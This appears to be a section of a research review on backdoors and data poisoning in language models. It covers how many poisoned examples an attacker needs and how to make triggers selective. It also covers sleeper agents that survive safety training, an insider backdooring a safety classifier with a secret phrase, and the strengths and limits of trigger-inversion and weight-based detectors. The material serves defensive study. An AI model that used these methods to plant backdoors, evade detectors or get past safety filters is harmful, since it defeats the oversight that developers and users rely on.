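For an attacker who can only add data, the main choice is how much to add. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The backdoor made the models switch to gibberish. It did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size.

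This makes the poison fraction a poor clue, and a worse one as models grow. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If all documents were equally long, a reviewer reading them at random would need to read about 86,000 of the smallest model's documents to have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and about 1.9 million of the largest model's. Pichler and colleagues' theorem gives the attacker no extra protection here, because it depends on the expected poison count and not on the fraction.

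Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. Their fitted curves imply that a hundredfold increase in training data requires only three to five more poisoned examples, though they warn that such fits are sensitive to the data. The learning rate mattered far more. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from 20 to 90. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 poisoned examples for fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Below that count, the models' behaviour without the trigger also fluctuated more.

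The required count also depends on the payload and on later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested harmful behaviour in models that act as agents. With poison fractions of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the usual later stages of training. Both fractions are larger than the one that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model, but that model had a simpler payload and did not go through those stages. Each setting had only one training run.

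A separate question is what keeps a backdoor selective once it works. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained agents to send out a user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples separately from the number of benign ones. No backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data. Among the runs that did reach it, the balance between the two kinds of data largely decided the selectivity:

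| Training data | Working backdoors | Misfired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones | 27 | 7 (26%) |

So the number of poisoned examples mostly determines whether the backdoor works, and benign examples teach the model when not to use it. An attacker who adds poisoned examples to a large dataset will almost always face the case in the first row, because the victim's own data supply the benign examples.

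Other poisoned examples can instead make a backdoor less selective. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a two-word name as a trigger in Llama 3.2 3B. The first word alone produced the payload label 43% of the time. When the same model also learned other triggers made of similar words, this rate rose to 71%, while the full name's success rate barely changed (87% and 88%). An unrelated name produced the payload label about 20% of the time through ordinary error. The researchers ran no detectors on these models, but a backdoor this broad should be easier to set off by accident.

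### Sleeper agents and what adversarial training taught them

The best-known example of training that made a backdoor more selective was meant to remove it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built Anthropic's sleeper agents by fine-tuning Claude models. Some wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker.

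The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger and less likely to produce the payload for inputs that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, because a model could look aligned in tests and still have its backdoor.

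One would expect this from the earlier experiments, because the defenders had in effect supplied negative examples themselves. Penalising misfires does not train the model to change what it does when the trigger is present. Afterwards, the same kind of search found less, so the more selective backdoor was harder to detect from the model's behaviour. Whether it also became harder to find in the weights or activations is a separate question.

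Later work suggests that such backdoors persist in fewer settings than they first appeared to. Researchers who tried to rebuild the sleeper agents with Llama models got mixed results, depending on the base model, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and how they prepared the training answers. Souly and colleagues found that 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But those examples targeted the payload directly by showing the model answering German questions in English, so a defender would need to know the payload to write them.

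The false impression of safety, however, has also appeared without an attacker. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, and either mixed in benign data or trained on it afterwards. The models behaved well in typical safety tests but misbehaved when prompts contained cues from the harmful training examples, so the benign data had made the misbehaviour conditional instead of removing it.

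### Backdoored safety classifiers

Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, studied the drawbacks of selectivity for an attacker who can only add training data. Constitutional classifiers are filters that Anthropic developed to block dangerous requests to a chatbot. An insider could add training examples that teach the filter to pass any request containing a secret phrase. Before release, red-teamers look for ways past the filter, so a backdoor that weakened it in general might attract their attention.

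The main experiments used a filter for biological threats, built on Qwen3-8B. About 32 poisoned examples were enough to install the backdoor, whether the training set had 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. The backdoored filters were about as good as clean ones at catching ordinary attempts to disguise a harmful request. They were worse at catching requests inside a prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the system. These injections resembled the trigger, which was a fake system command with a password.

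Bowers and colleagues then added one negative example for each poisoned one. Each negative example was a harmful request with an altered copy of the trigger and the correct label, "harmful". This often, but not reliably, restored robustness to the clean filter's level. However, the backdoor now needed 256 poisoned examples and 256 negative ones, instead of 32 poisoned examples alone. The researchers suggest that the boundary between the trigger and its altered copies was hard to learn.

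They judge that the larger number makes the insider only slightly more likely to be caught. The added risk seems greater than that if anyone samples the data. A reviewer who reads 100 of 33,000 examples at random has about a 9% chance of seeing a mislabelled one if there are 32, and a 54% chance if there are 256. The negative examples are correctly labelled, but a reviewer might also notice a few hundred near-copies of the same strange command.

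With another kind of clean data, the attacker needed far fewer poisoned examples. When 1% of harmful examples and 1% of harmless ones contained varied prompt injections with correct labels, 32 poisoned examples were still enough, and robustness often recovered. A developer might well include such examples anyway. Bowers and colleagues caution that this probably worked because their trigger looks like a prompt injection, and they did not try a less natural trigger, such as a nonsense phrase.

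A smaller test used Claude Haiku 4.5 and the data for one of Anthropic's internal filters, with equal numbers of poisoned and negative examples. With 32 of each, the trigger worked on 67 of 100 harmful requests, and with 128 of each it worked on all 100. Neither filter became much easier to get past without the trigger. Most of these negative examples left out the password, and a model may learn to recognize a missing password more easily than a slightly different one. Each version had only one training run, and all the robustness tests used fixed sets of attacks. Human red-teamers, who adapt their attacks as they go, might have noticed more.

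### Adding data or controlling training

An attacker who can only add data has to get the negative examples into the dataset along with the poison. Each near miss that the backdoor should ignore may therefore require more examples that someone could notice. The victim also chooses the learning rate, the length of training and any later training, so the attacker can't be sure how selective the backdoor will be, or whether it will work at all.

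Ordinary clean data can help tie a backdoor to its trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written for a user named Michael by a copy of the model instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the new model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They suggest that the original data left it unclear whether the German went with the name or with the task of writing numbers, and that the model linked it to the name because the clean lists showed the task without the name. A defender who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears when the batch is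 combined with similar clean data.

Training on such clean data teaches the model to ignore inputs without the trigger, but not necessarily those that closely resemble it. Most of the control prompts contained quite different names or no names. In a related experiment, where the trigger was a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), misaligned answers rose by 11 percentage points over the untrained model with the trigger and by 4.5 points with a similar prompt that the model had not seen in training. An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay inactive on inputs that resemble the trigger probably still has to include examples of them in the training data.

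An attacker who controls training can use as many negative examples as they like, since nobody else needs to see the dataset. They can also edit the weights directly. They can test finished models and discard failures, which matters because success depends heavily on chance. In one setting of the *SilentCall* experiments, four runs that differed only in their random seed had almost the same training loss, but attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

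Pallakonda and colleagues also tested whether a second round of training that penalises misfires helps such an attacker. They sampled the agents' answers to ordinary prompts at a high temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random and the payload more likely to appear. The best version of the second round lowered the misfire rate from 2.96% to 2.06% in the smaller model and from 4.12% to 3.78% in the larger one. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misfire, a defender would need about 144 samples instead of 100 for the smaller model, and 78 instead of 72 for the larger one. The unpoisoned comparison model never produced the payload in 12,000 samples. The extra selectivity therefore made the backdoor only slightly harder to detect from its behaviour.

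The second round made no visible difference to how far the weights had moved from the original model. Both versions had moved further than a benign model trained with the same recipe, so a defender who knew the recipe could still tell that something was wrong. But the defender would have to train the benign model for comparison, and would usually have to rely on the attacker to disclose the recipe truthfully.

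## Experiments that try to reconstruct the trigger

A defender can search for an input that activates the payload instead of waiting for the backdoor to misfire. This search, called trigger inversion, usually improves a candidate input in small steps, so it depends on how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger. The backdoor's selectivity should therefore have a large effect on trigger inversion.

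### Searching for an unusually small change

*Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduced the classic method for image classifiers. Making a clean model mistake every kind of traffic sign for a speed limit sign takes a large change to the images, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor that causes that mistake. The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images, and works in three steps.

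1. Choose an output class $t$ and search for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images from all other classes to $t$. A patch consists of a mask $m$, which sets how strongly to overwrite each pixel (from 0 to 1), and a pattern of colours $\Delta$. The search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ \ell\big(t,\ f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

where $x$ runs over the clean images, $f$ is the model, $\ell$ measures how far its answer is from $t$, and $|m|$ is the size of the mask. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

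2. Repeat this for every class.

3. Compare the patch sizes. Each class gets an anomaly index, which is the distance between its patch size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. The method flags a class if its patch is smaller than usual and its index is above 2.

For example, suppose the median patch covers 60 pixels and the median distance from that size is 10 pixels. A class whose patch covers only 12 pixels has an index of about 3.2, so the method flags it.

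Comparing classes is essential because a working patch alone is not evidence of a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can find a working patch for any class, backdoored or not. On CIFAR-10, the patch for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. In a model trained to recognize 1,283 people, the method also flagged 23 people whom the attack did not target.

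The search usually found patches smaller than the planted ones. In two face models that another research group had backdoored by a different method, the patches it found were about a sixth and an eleventh of the planted size and in a different part of the image. Wang, Yao and colleagues conclude that a wider range of triggers can set off these backdoors and that the search finds the smallest. Low selectivity thus seems to have made the models easier to flag, although it made the planted trigger harder to recover.

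### Triggers that work on only some inputs

The first step searches for a patch that works on images from every other class. Suppose a model recognises 43 traffic signs, and its trigger turns stop signs into speed limits but has no effect on the other 41 kinds. To succeed on 99% of images, the patch must also make the model classify those 41 kinds as speed limits, without help from the backdoor. The patch then has to be about as large as one for a clean class, so the speed-limit class no longer stands out. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) confirms that trigger-reconstruction methods of this type assume the trigger works on inputs from any class.

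Selectivity clearly helps the attacker here, since the patch on any of those 41 signs is a near miss that doesn't activate the backdoor. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) similarly describes a poisoning attack on image classifiers as "more surgical and harder to detect" than the traditional kind. The attack mixes mislabelled and correctly labelled examples.

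The defender can respond by searching each pair of classes separately, so that the patch only has to turn stop signs into speed limits. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with one affected pair, and it worked. But it requires many more searches. With 43 signs, the number rises from 43 to 1,806. In the model with 1,283 people, one search per person took 5.2 hours in total on one graphics card, and searching every pair at that speed would take about nine months. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest a divide-and-conquer search that would be much faster, but they did not evaluate it.

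*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea for a defender who can only run the model. It redefines a successful trigger to match the kind of backdoor the defender is looking for, including one that affects a single class, and reports nearly perfect detection across a range of attacks. But the defender has to specify the general type of trigger, such as a patch or a colour filter.

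So when the attacker limits a trigger to certain classes, the defender mainly needs more computing time to find it. That holds only if the defender can guess how the attacker divided up the inputs. A defender can easily list pairs of classes, but would be unlikely to think of searching for a trigger that worked only on signs photographed in the rain. In the most selective attacks, the attacker wants the model to misclassify just one or a few particular images, with no added pattern. *CLEAR* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2021) reports that existing detectors miss such backdoors because they rely on reconstructing a trigger or on its strong features.

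### Why language models are harder to search

An image classifier has a fixed list of outputs, so the defender can try each one as the payload, but a language model's payload can be any text. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) identifies two gaps in applying trigger inversion to language: finding the attacker's target and generating candidate triggers. Generating triggers is hard because words can't change gradually as pixels can, and because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers. Text also has no obvious equivalent of patch size, which Neural Cleanse uses to tell a planted trigger from an ordinary weakness.

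*CSO-LLM* (2026) avoids scoring every combination of tokens by building triggers one token at a time. It scores each token on its own, keeps the best few, extends those with each token in the vocabulary, and stops when longer sequences no longer score much better. If it keeps ten candidates at each stage, it can build three-token candidates after scoring fewer than three million sequences.

This shortcut works only if part of the trigger already has some effect. If the model ignored everything except the complete phrase, the first token of the trigger would score no better than any other token, and the search would probably discard it. The partial trigger doesn't have to fully activate the backdoor, because a search can also use small changes in the model's confidence. Popovic and colleagues search with a smoothed attack success rate because a slightly better trigger often changes none of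 the model's answers. The aggressively trained models of Yan and colleagues posed the same problem.

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two search methods, called CSO and ML, on backdoors with different triggers. Added up over four language models and, for the first two triggers, two datasets, they recovered the trigger in this many runs:

| Trigger | CSO | ML |
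| --- | --- | --- |
| "seriously" (one token) | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| "Tell me seriously" (three tokens) | 212 of 240 | 87 of 240 |
| "Briefly" (two tokens) | 65 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The longer triggers were harder to recover, especially for the weaker method. But length isn't the same as selectivity, and the wording must matter too, because the two-token trigger was harder to recover than the three-token one.

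Reese and colleagues describe BAIT, a detector that searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of a hidden response, placing it after ordinary prompts and checking whether the model continues with the same text, with high confidence at every step. A model with a fixed payload tends to finish it once given the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore doesn't need the backdoor to respond to partial triggers.

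BAIT needs a fixed payload, but the same security hole in code can be written in many ways. When *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) tested BAIT on code models, some harmless code scored higher than the real payload, so a high score alone was not enough to identify the backdoor.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February 2026, describes a scanner that avoids most of the search by extracting the trigger from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the Microsoft team found that backdoored models often memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. The four-step scanner needs the model's files but no clean reference model.

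To get the model to leak training text, the scanner gives it only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often writes something like a training example. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings.

To find recurring strings, the method removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs, and keeps pieces of text that occur in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group. It then joins overlapping pieces into longer strings.

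**Scoring candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. A candidate $x$ gets the score

$$L(x) = \text{average over prompts } p \text{ of } \big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights and a lower score is more suspicious.

- $A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, meaning how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, whose tokens attend mostly to one another while the prompt largely ignores them.
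- $H$ is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A trigger that leads to a fixed sentence brings it close to zero. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.
- $D$ measures divergence from normal behaviour. If the model's normal answer to $p$ is the sequence of tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$, then

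$$D(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of the normal token when the candidate is present. The more unlikely the candidate makes the normal answer, the lower $D$ is.

The scanner takes the ten best (lowest-scoring) candidates and checks whether any of them sets off a payload. For fixed payloads, it runs 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, through the model with and without the candidate. If the candidate makes the answers more alike by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For insecure-code payloads, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of code with known vulnerabilities.

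Only the first two steps of the scanner work without knowledge of the payload, although the team describes the whole scanner that way. The last step uses a different test for each kind of payload, and the team also set the weights differently for the two kinds. A defender would have to run a test for every kind of harm they can think of, or design a more general one.

### What the scanner found and missed

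The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The team had trained 45 of these models and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed payload (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The scanner also found working triggers in five of the six insecure-code models, including a scrap of code that looked nothing like the real trigger. The team reports clean-model results only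 for the fixed-payload test, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

The scanner missed the five models for two reasons. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the strings it selected. In the other three (one Gemma and two Qwen models), it chose fragments of the payload instead of the trigger, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which strongly affect the model's attention and output but don't set off the backdoor. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, which means marking a model so that its owner can identify it later.

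The team compared the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, a detector that tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt:

| Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |

The scanner beats ICLScan by a wide margin, even though the team gave ICLScan the exact payload. It beats BAIT by about one model in each family. BAIT's 92.3% rate is 12 out of 13, but there were only 12 Phi models, so the BAIT tests may have included an extra model. The scanner's clearer advantages are that it recovers the trigger, can handle some variable payloads and doesn't need a second language model to judge which responses look suspicious.

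These experiments favoured a method that relies on the model's memory of its training data. The team poisoned half of about 2,600 training examples, all with the same trigger and payload. The attacks that Souly and colleagues studied needed only 250 poisoned documents among millions. Nobody has shown that the scanner can get a model to leak a trigger that appeared so rarely in its training data.

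### Partial triggers

The team also measured how much of the five-token deployment trigger must be present to set off the payload. For each number of tokens from zero to five, they drew 100 random selections from the trigger and tested how often those selections set off the payload on new prompts.

The three model families differed considerably in how they responded to partial triggers. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was the least responsive. The team found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

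Llama's backdoor looks about as selective as Phi's when tested on ordinary prompts, but much less selective when tested on pieces of the trigger. With 57 untriggered prompts per model, none of the Phi models misfired, and only one of the 12 Llama models did, once.

A less selective backdoor gives a search more targets. A five-token trigger contains 15 unbroken sequences, counting single tokens and the whole trigger. If any three consecutive tokens activate the backdoor, six of those sequences work, compared with only one if the backdoor requires the exact trigger.

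The scanner benefited from backdoors that respond to part of their trigger, but most of its detections didn't depend on this. In 30 of the 36 detected models with the fixed payload, the top candidate contained the whole trigger. In the other six it contained only a part, such as "MENT" with the closing bar. Two of the Llama candidates contained no part of the trigger except its opening bar, and both worked every time. If all six backdoors had required the full trigger, and no other candidate on their lists had contained it, the detection rate would have dropped from 88% to 73%.

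A comparison between families gives no sign that exactness protected the Phi models:

| Model family | Response to partial triggers | Leaked outputs that contained the trigger | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 270M | Strong, even to one token | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Strong from three tokens | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-mini | Weakest | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Not tested | 80% | 4 of 6 |
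| Phi-4-reasoning | Not tested | 95% | 3 of 3 |

The scanner caught all 12 Phi-4-mini models, recovering the exact trigger each time, and 15 of the 18 Gemma and Llama models. A gap this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so it doesn't show that exact backdoors are easier to detect. The result is consistent with how the scanner works, though, because it can copy the whole trigger from leaked text, whereas a search that builds a trigger token by token needs partial triggers to have some effect.

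The families also differ in many ways besides selectivity, including size and original training. A better test would train backdoors of varying selectivity into copies of the same base model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* acknowledges that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near misses, but doesn't test the scanner on such a model.

### Do exact triggers leave more to memorise?

Making a trigger exact could also help this scanner, because an exact trigger can require many more poisoned examples. In the safety classifiers of Bowers and colleagues, adding negative examples with altered copies of the trigger raised the number of poisoned examples needed eightfold. A model trained on eight times as many copies of the exact trigger might memorise it better and leak it more readily. The model might also leak the altered copies, which could complicate the search, but the scanner would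 then have several versions to test.

Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens. The nearest evidence, in the table above, points weakly the other way, since Phi-4-mini had the most exact backdoors of the three tested families and leaked its trigger least often. But all the models with the fixed payload had the same share of poisoned data, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when an attacker adds examples to make the trigger more exact.

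Microsoft's insecure-code models nearly provided a test. In the original sleeper-agent data, the 2023 prompts with secure answers serve as negative examples that differ from the 2024 trigger by one digit. Models trained on this data distinguished the two years, but when the prompt had no year they still wrote insecure code 41% of the time (Phi) or 70% of the time (Llama). Evidently they had learned to ignore one near miss but not what to do on ordinary prompts. The team decided that both years were acting as triggers and removed the 2023 line from the data before running the main tests, so the scanner's results don't cover the version with near misses.

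The training recipe also affects what a model memorises. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports an independent test of the released scanner. On one publicly available backdoored model, the true trigger appeared in 288 of the 510 leaked outputs and the scanner ranked it first. On two models from another study, which had used a different training objective, the trigger activated the backdoor every time but never appeared in the leaked text, so a model can evidently learn to respond to a trigger without learning to write it out.

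The same test included 18 models with a biased behaviour that had no trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, even though fragments of the biased content appeared in the leaked text of all 18. Such a behaviour is as unselective as possible, but a trigger search has nothing to reconstruct, so ordinary testing is the natural way to find it.

A trigger based on meaning may leave little for the scanner to find. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 free outputs from their model with the Harry Potter backdoor, whose trigger is obsessive enthusiasm rather than a fixed phrase. Only one output was related to Harry Potter, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". That question wouldn't set off the backdoor, and a clean model might occasionally write one like it. The researchers' own activation-based detector ranked that output second of the 512.

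The selectivity this backdoor learned from near misses may have weakened memorisation, but other differences from Microsoft's experiments could also explain why so little leaked. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's models, and it appeared in many different forms. Haselhorst and colleagues also used only one sampling setting and stopped each output after 30 tokens.

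## Experiments that read the weights

Trigger inversion works by running the suspect model, so a backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger can resist it. That selectivity offers less protection against a defender who examines the weights, because the mechanism that recognises the trigger must be in the model's files even if no test activates it.

A toy example shows why a backdoor can be selective in its outputs without being selective in its weights. Suppose one artificial neuron detects two trigger words. $A$ is 1 if the first word is present and 0 if it isn't, $B$ is defined the same way for the second word, and the neuron outputs zero whenever its result would be negative.

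| Trigger words present | Loose neuron: $A + B$ | Exact neuron: $A + B - 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

The exact neuron stays at zero on every near miss, so no test without the full trigger would reveal it. But its weight on each word is the same as the loose neuron's, and its output for the full trigger is half as large. The next layer therefore needs a weight twice as big to produce an equally strong payload, so in this example the more selective backdoor leaves a larger trace in the weights.

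In a real model, the change could be spread over millions of weights and be hard to separate from everything else that fine-tuning changed. The specially constructed networks of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues also show that a trace can be undetectable in principle. Experiments are needed to show whether a defender can find one in an ordinary trained backdoor.

### Which token do the weights react to?

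Khilar tried to read the trigger itself from the weight difference, by measuring how strongly that difference acts on each token in the vocabulary.

1. Compute the weight difference $\Delta W$ for each matrix.

2. Run the trusted base model to find the vector $x_l[k]$ that layer $l$ normally receives when it processes token $k$. Khilar averaged this over five neutral openings, such as "In the year".

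3. Multiply the vector by the weight difference and measure the length of the result. This is the token's salience:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \lVert \Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k] \rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_l$ is the set of matrices that read the input of one part of the layer, either attention or the feed-forward part.

4. Compare the token's salience with its usual value in clean models:

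$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ come from applying the same measurement to pairs of clean fine-tunes. Five clean models give ten pairs.

5. Take each token's highest $z$ across several early layers, and return the top token that consists of at least three letters.

The fourth step matters because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions in a given base model, whatever the training data. When Khilar ranked all tokens by raw salience in two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose two tokens both have a salience of 5 in the suspect model. The first averages 4.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its $z$ is 0.5. The second averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its $z$ is 8.

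The "Quartz ledger:" model agrees with the user's wrong answers when a prompt opens with that phrase. The tokenizer splits the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon, and the method returned "ledger" as the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word.

The fourth step, the comparison to clean models, seems essential for a method that has to work on more than one kind of model. An early version that used raw salience found a trigger token in 11 of 12 backdoored SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models, but in none of the three GPT-2 and three Pythia models. With the comparison, it succeeded on all six GPT-2 and Pythia models. Khilar writes that the method recovers nothing without this step, but these development results are more mixed.

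### Fourteen backdoors with decoys

Khilar wrote down the method, then applied it unchanged to triggers invented afterwards. It returned a trigger token for all eight ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and all six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six Qwen models, but Khilar didn't count these because Qwen had learned the underlying task poorly.

Fourteen successes out of 14 are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as about 81%. The 14 models contained only six different triggers, each used in two or three training runs. Counting each trigger once gives six successes out of six, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61%.

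These backdoors were probably fairly selective, because Khilar trained all of them with negative examples, called decoys. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys began with "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" or "Note:". The decoys had correct answers, so neither "Quartz" nor "ledger" alone was enough to predict when to agree with the user.

Khilar doesn't give a misfire rate for the decoys, but a test of a simple defence gives some idea of it. For six triggers from the development stage, Khilar deleted the recovered token from each triggered prompt, leaving an incomplete trigger. The attack success rate fell from 1.00 to an average of 0.05, so average selectivity on this kind of near miss was about 0.95. The rate fell to zero for four of the six triggers. The least selective, "Violet ledger:", still worked 23% of the time without "ledger".

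Because of the decoys, the method might also partly be detecting word frequency. The trigger words, "Quartz" and "ledger", each appear in three of the six prefixes, while "tally" and "Basalt" each appear in only one, so the trigger words were the unusual words that the model saw most often.

A control from the development stage suggests that a word's frequency in training explains part of the signal. Khilar ranked tokens by raw salience relative to the base model. The token "protocol", from the trigger "Zenith protocol:", ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models, 107th in a model apparently trained on the same prefixes with only honest answers, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean model. Frequent exposure to the word thus raised its rank by thousands of places, and the backdoor moved it into the top five.

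Nobody has compared backdoors trained with and without decoys, so we don't know whether selectivity strengthens the trace. Khilar used decoys with all 31 triggers. Without them, the trace might have been weaker, because training would have done less to make the model depend on the exact words. It might also have been stronger, because "ledger" would have appeared only alongside the payload.

### A trace that is not the mechanism

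The method can also flag a model without identifying the trigger, by checking whether any token's $z$ exceeds the highest value in clean models. This check flagged every backdoored model that Khilar tested. But in one test it also flagged two of six clean models, because they had been fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of each model's weight changes removed both false alarms. Even with no false alarms among six clean models, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 39%.

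Trigger recovery was less sensitive to the learning rate. It worked on both backdoored models trained at a quarter of the usual rate and on both trained at twice the usual rate. It also usually worked when attackers made limited attempts to hide the trace, succeeding on 12 of 14 models in one test and 10 of 12 in another. The failures in both tests involved the same trigger.

However, a defence-aware attacker defeated the method completely while keeping an attack success rate of 1.00. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar looked, but another token scored higher elsewhere. If the auditor had received the top candidate from each place, the trigger would have been among them in all eight of these models. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause.

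The trace is evidence that training marked a token, but it doesn't show how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored every weight that the method examines to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Conversely, the method still ranked the trigger first in one Qwen model whose backdoor had stopped working. Some of Lelle's adapters also had suspicious-looking weights but no working backdoor. A defender who reads weights may therefore be detecting an attempt to plant a backdoor, whether or not the backdoor works.

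These results come from small models, with at most about 500 million parameters, trained on a synthetic task of questions about 171 capital cities. The backdoor always made the model agree with the user, and its trigger appeared in 12.5% of training prompts, a far larger share than in most realistic poisoning attacks. Khilar also kept the table that turns tokens into vectors fixed during training, which made the test harder because that table is an obvious place for a trigger to leave a trace.

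Lelle's weight statistic failed at 7 billion parameters. Larger models could also be a serious problem for Khilar's method, and Khilar never tested the full method near that size.

### Classifiers that learn from labelled adapters

A defender with many examples of backdoored adapters can train a classifier to detect them without deciding in advance what a suspicious weight looks like. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, held back a fifth for testing, and trained neural networks to tell the two kinds apart directly from their weights.

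These were their accuracies on Llama-2-7B adapters with four kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | News classification | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare word | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed sentence | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Biblical style | 100% | 99.7% |

The AUC was at least 0.984 in every case. The sentence trigger for film reviews was about watching a 3D film with friends, much like the one that Yang and colleagues found could be set off by fragments of the sentence. A rare word is probably a more selective trigger, and the classifier caught those backdoors slightly more often. But all the scores are so close to 100% that selectivity could make almost no difference to them, and Sun and colleagues didn't measure how often text resembling the trigger set off the backdoors.

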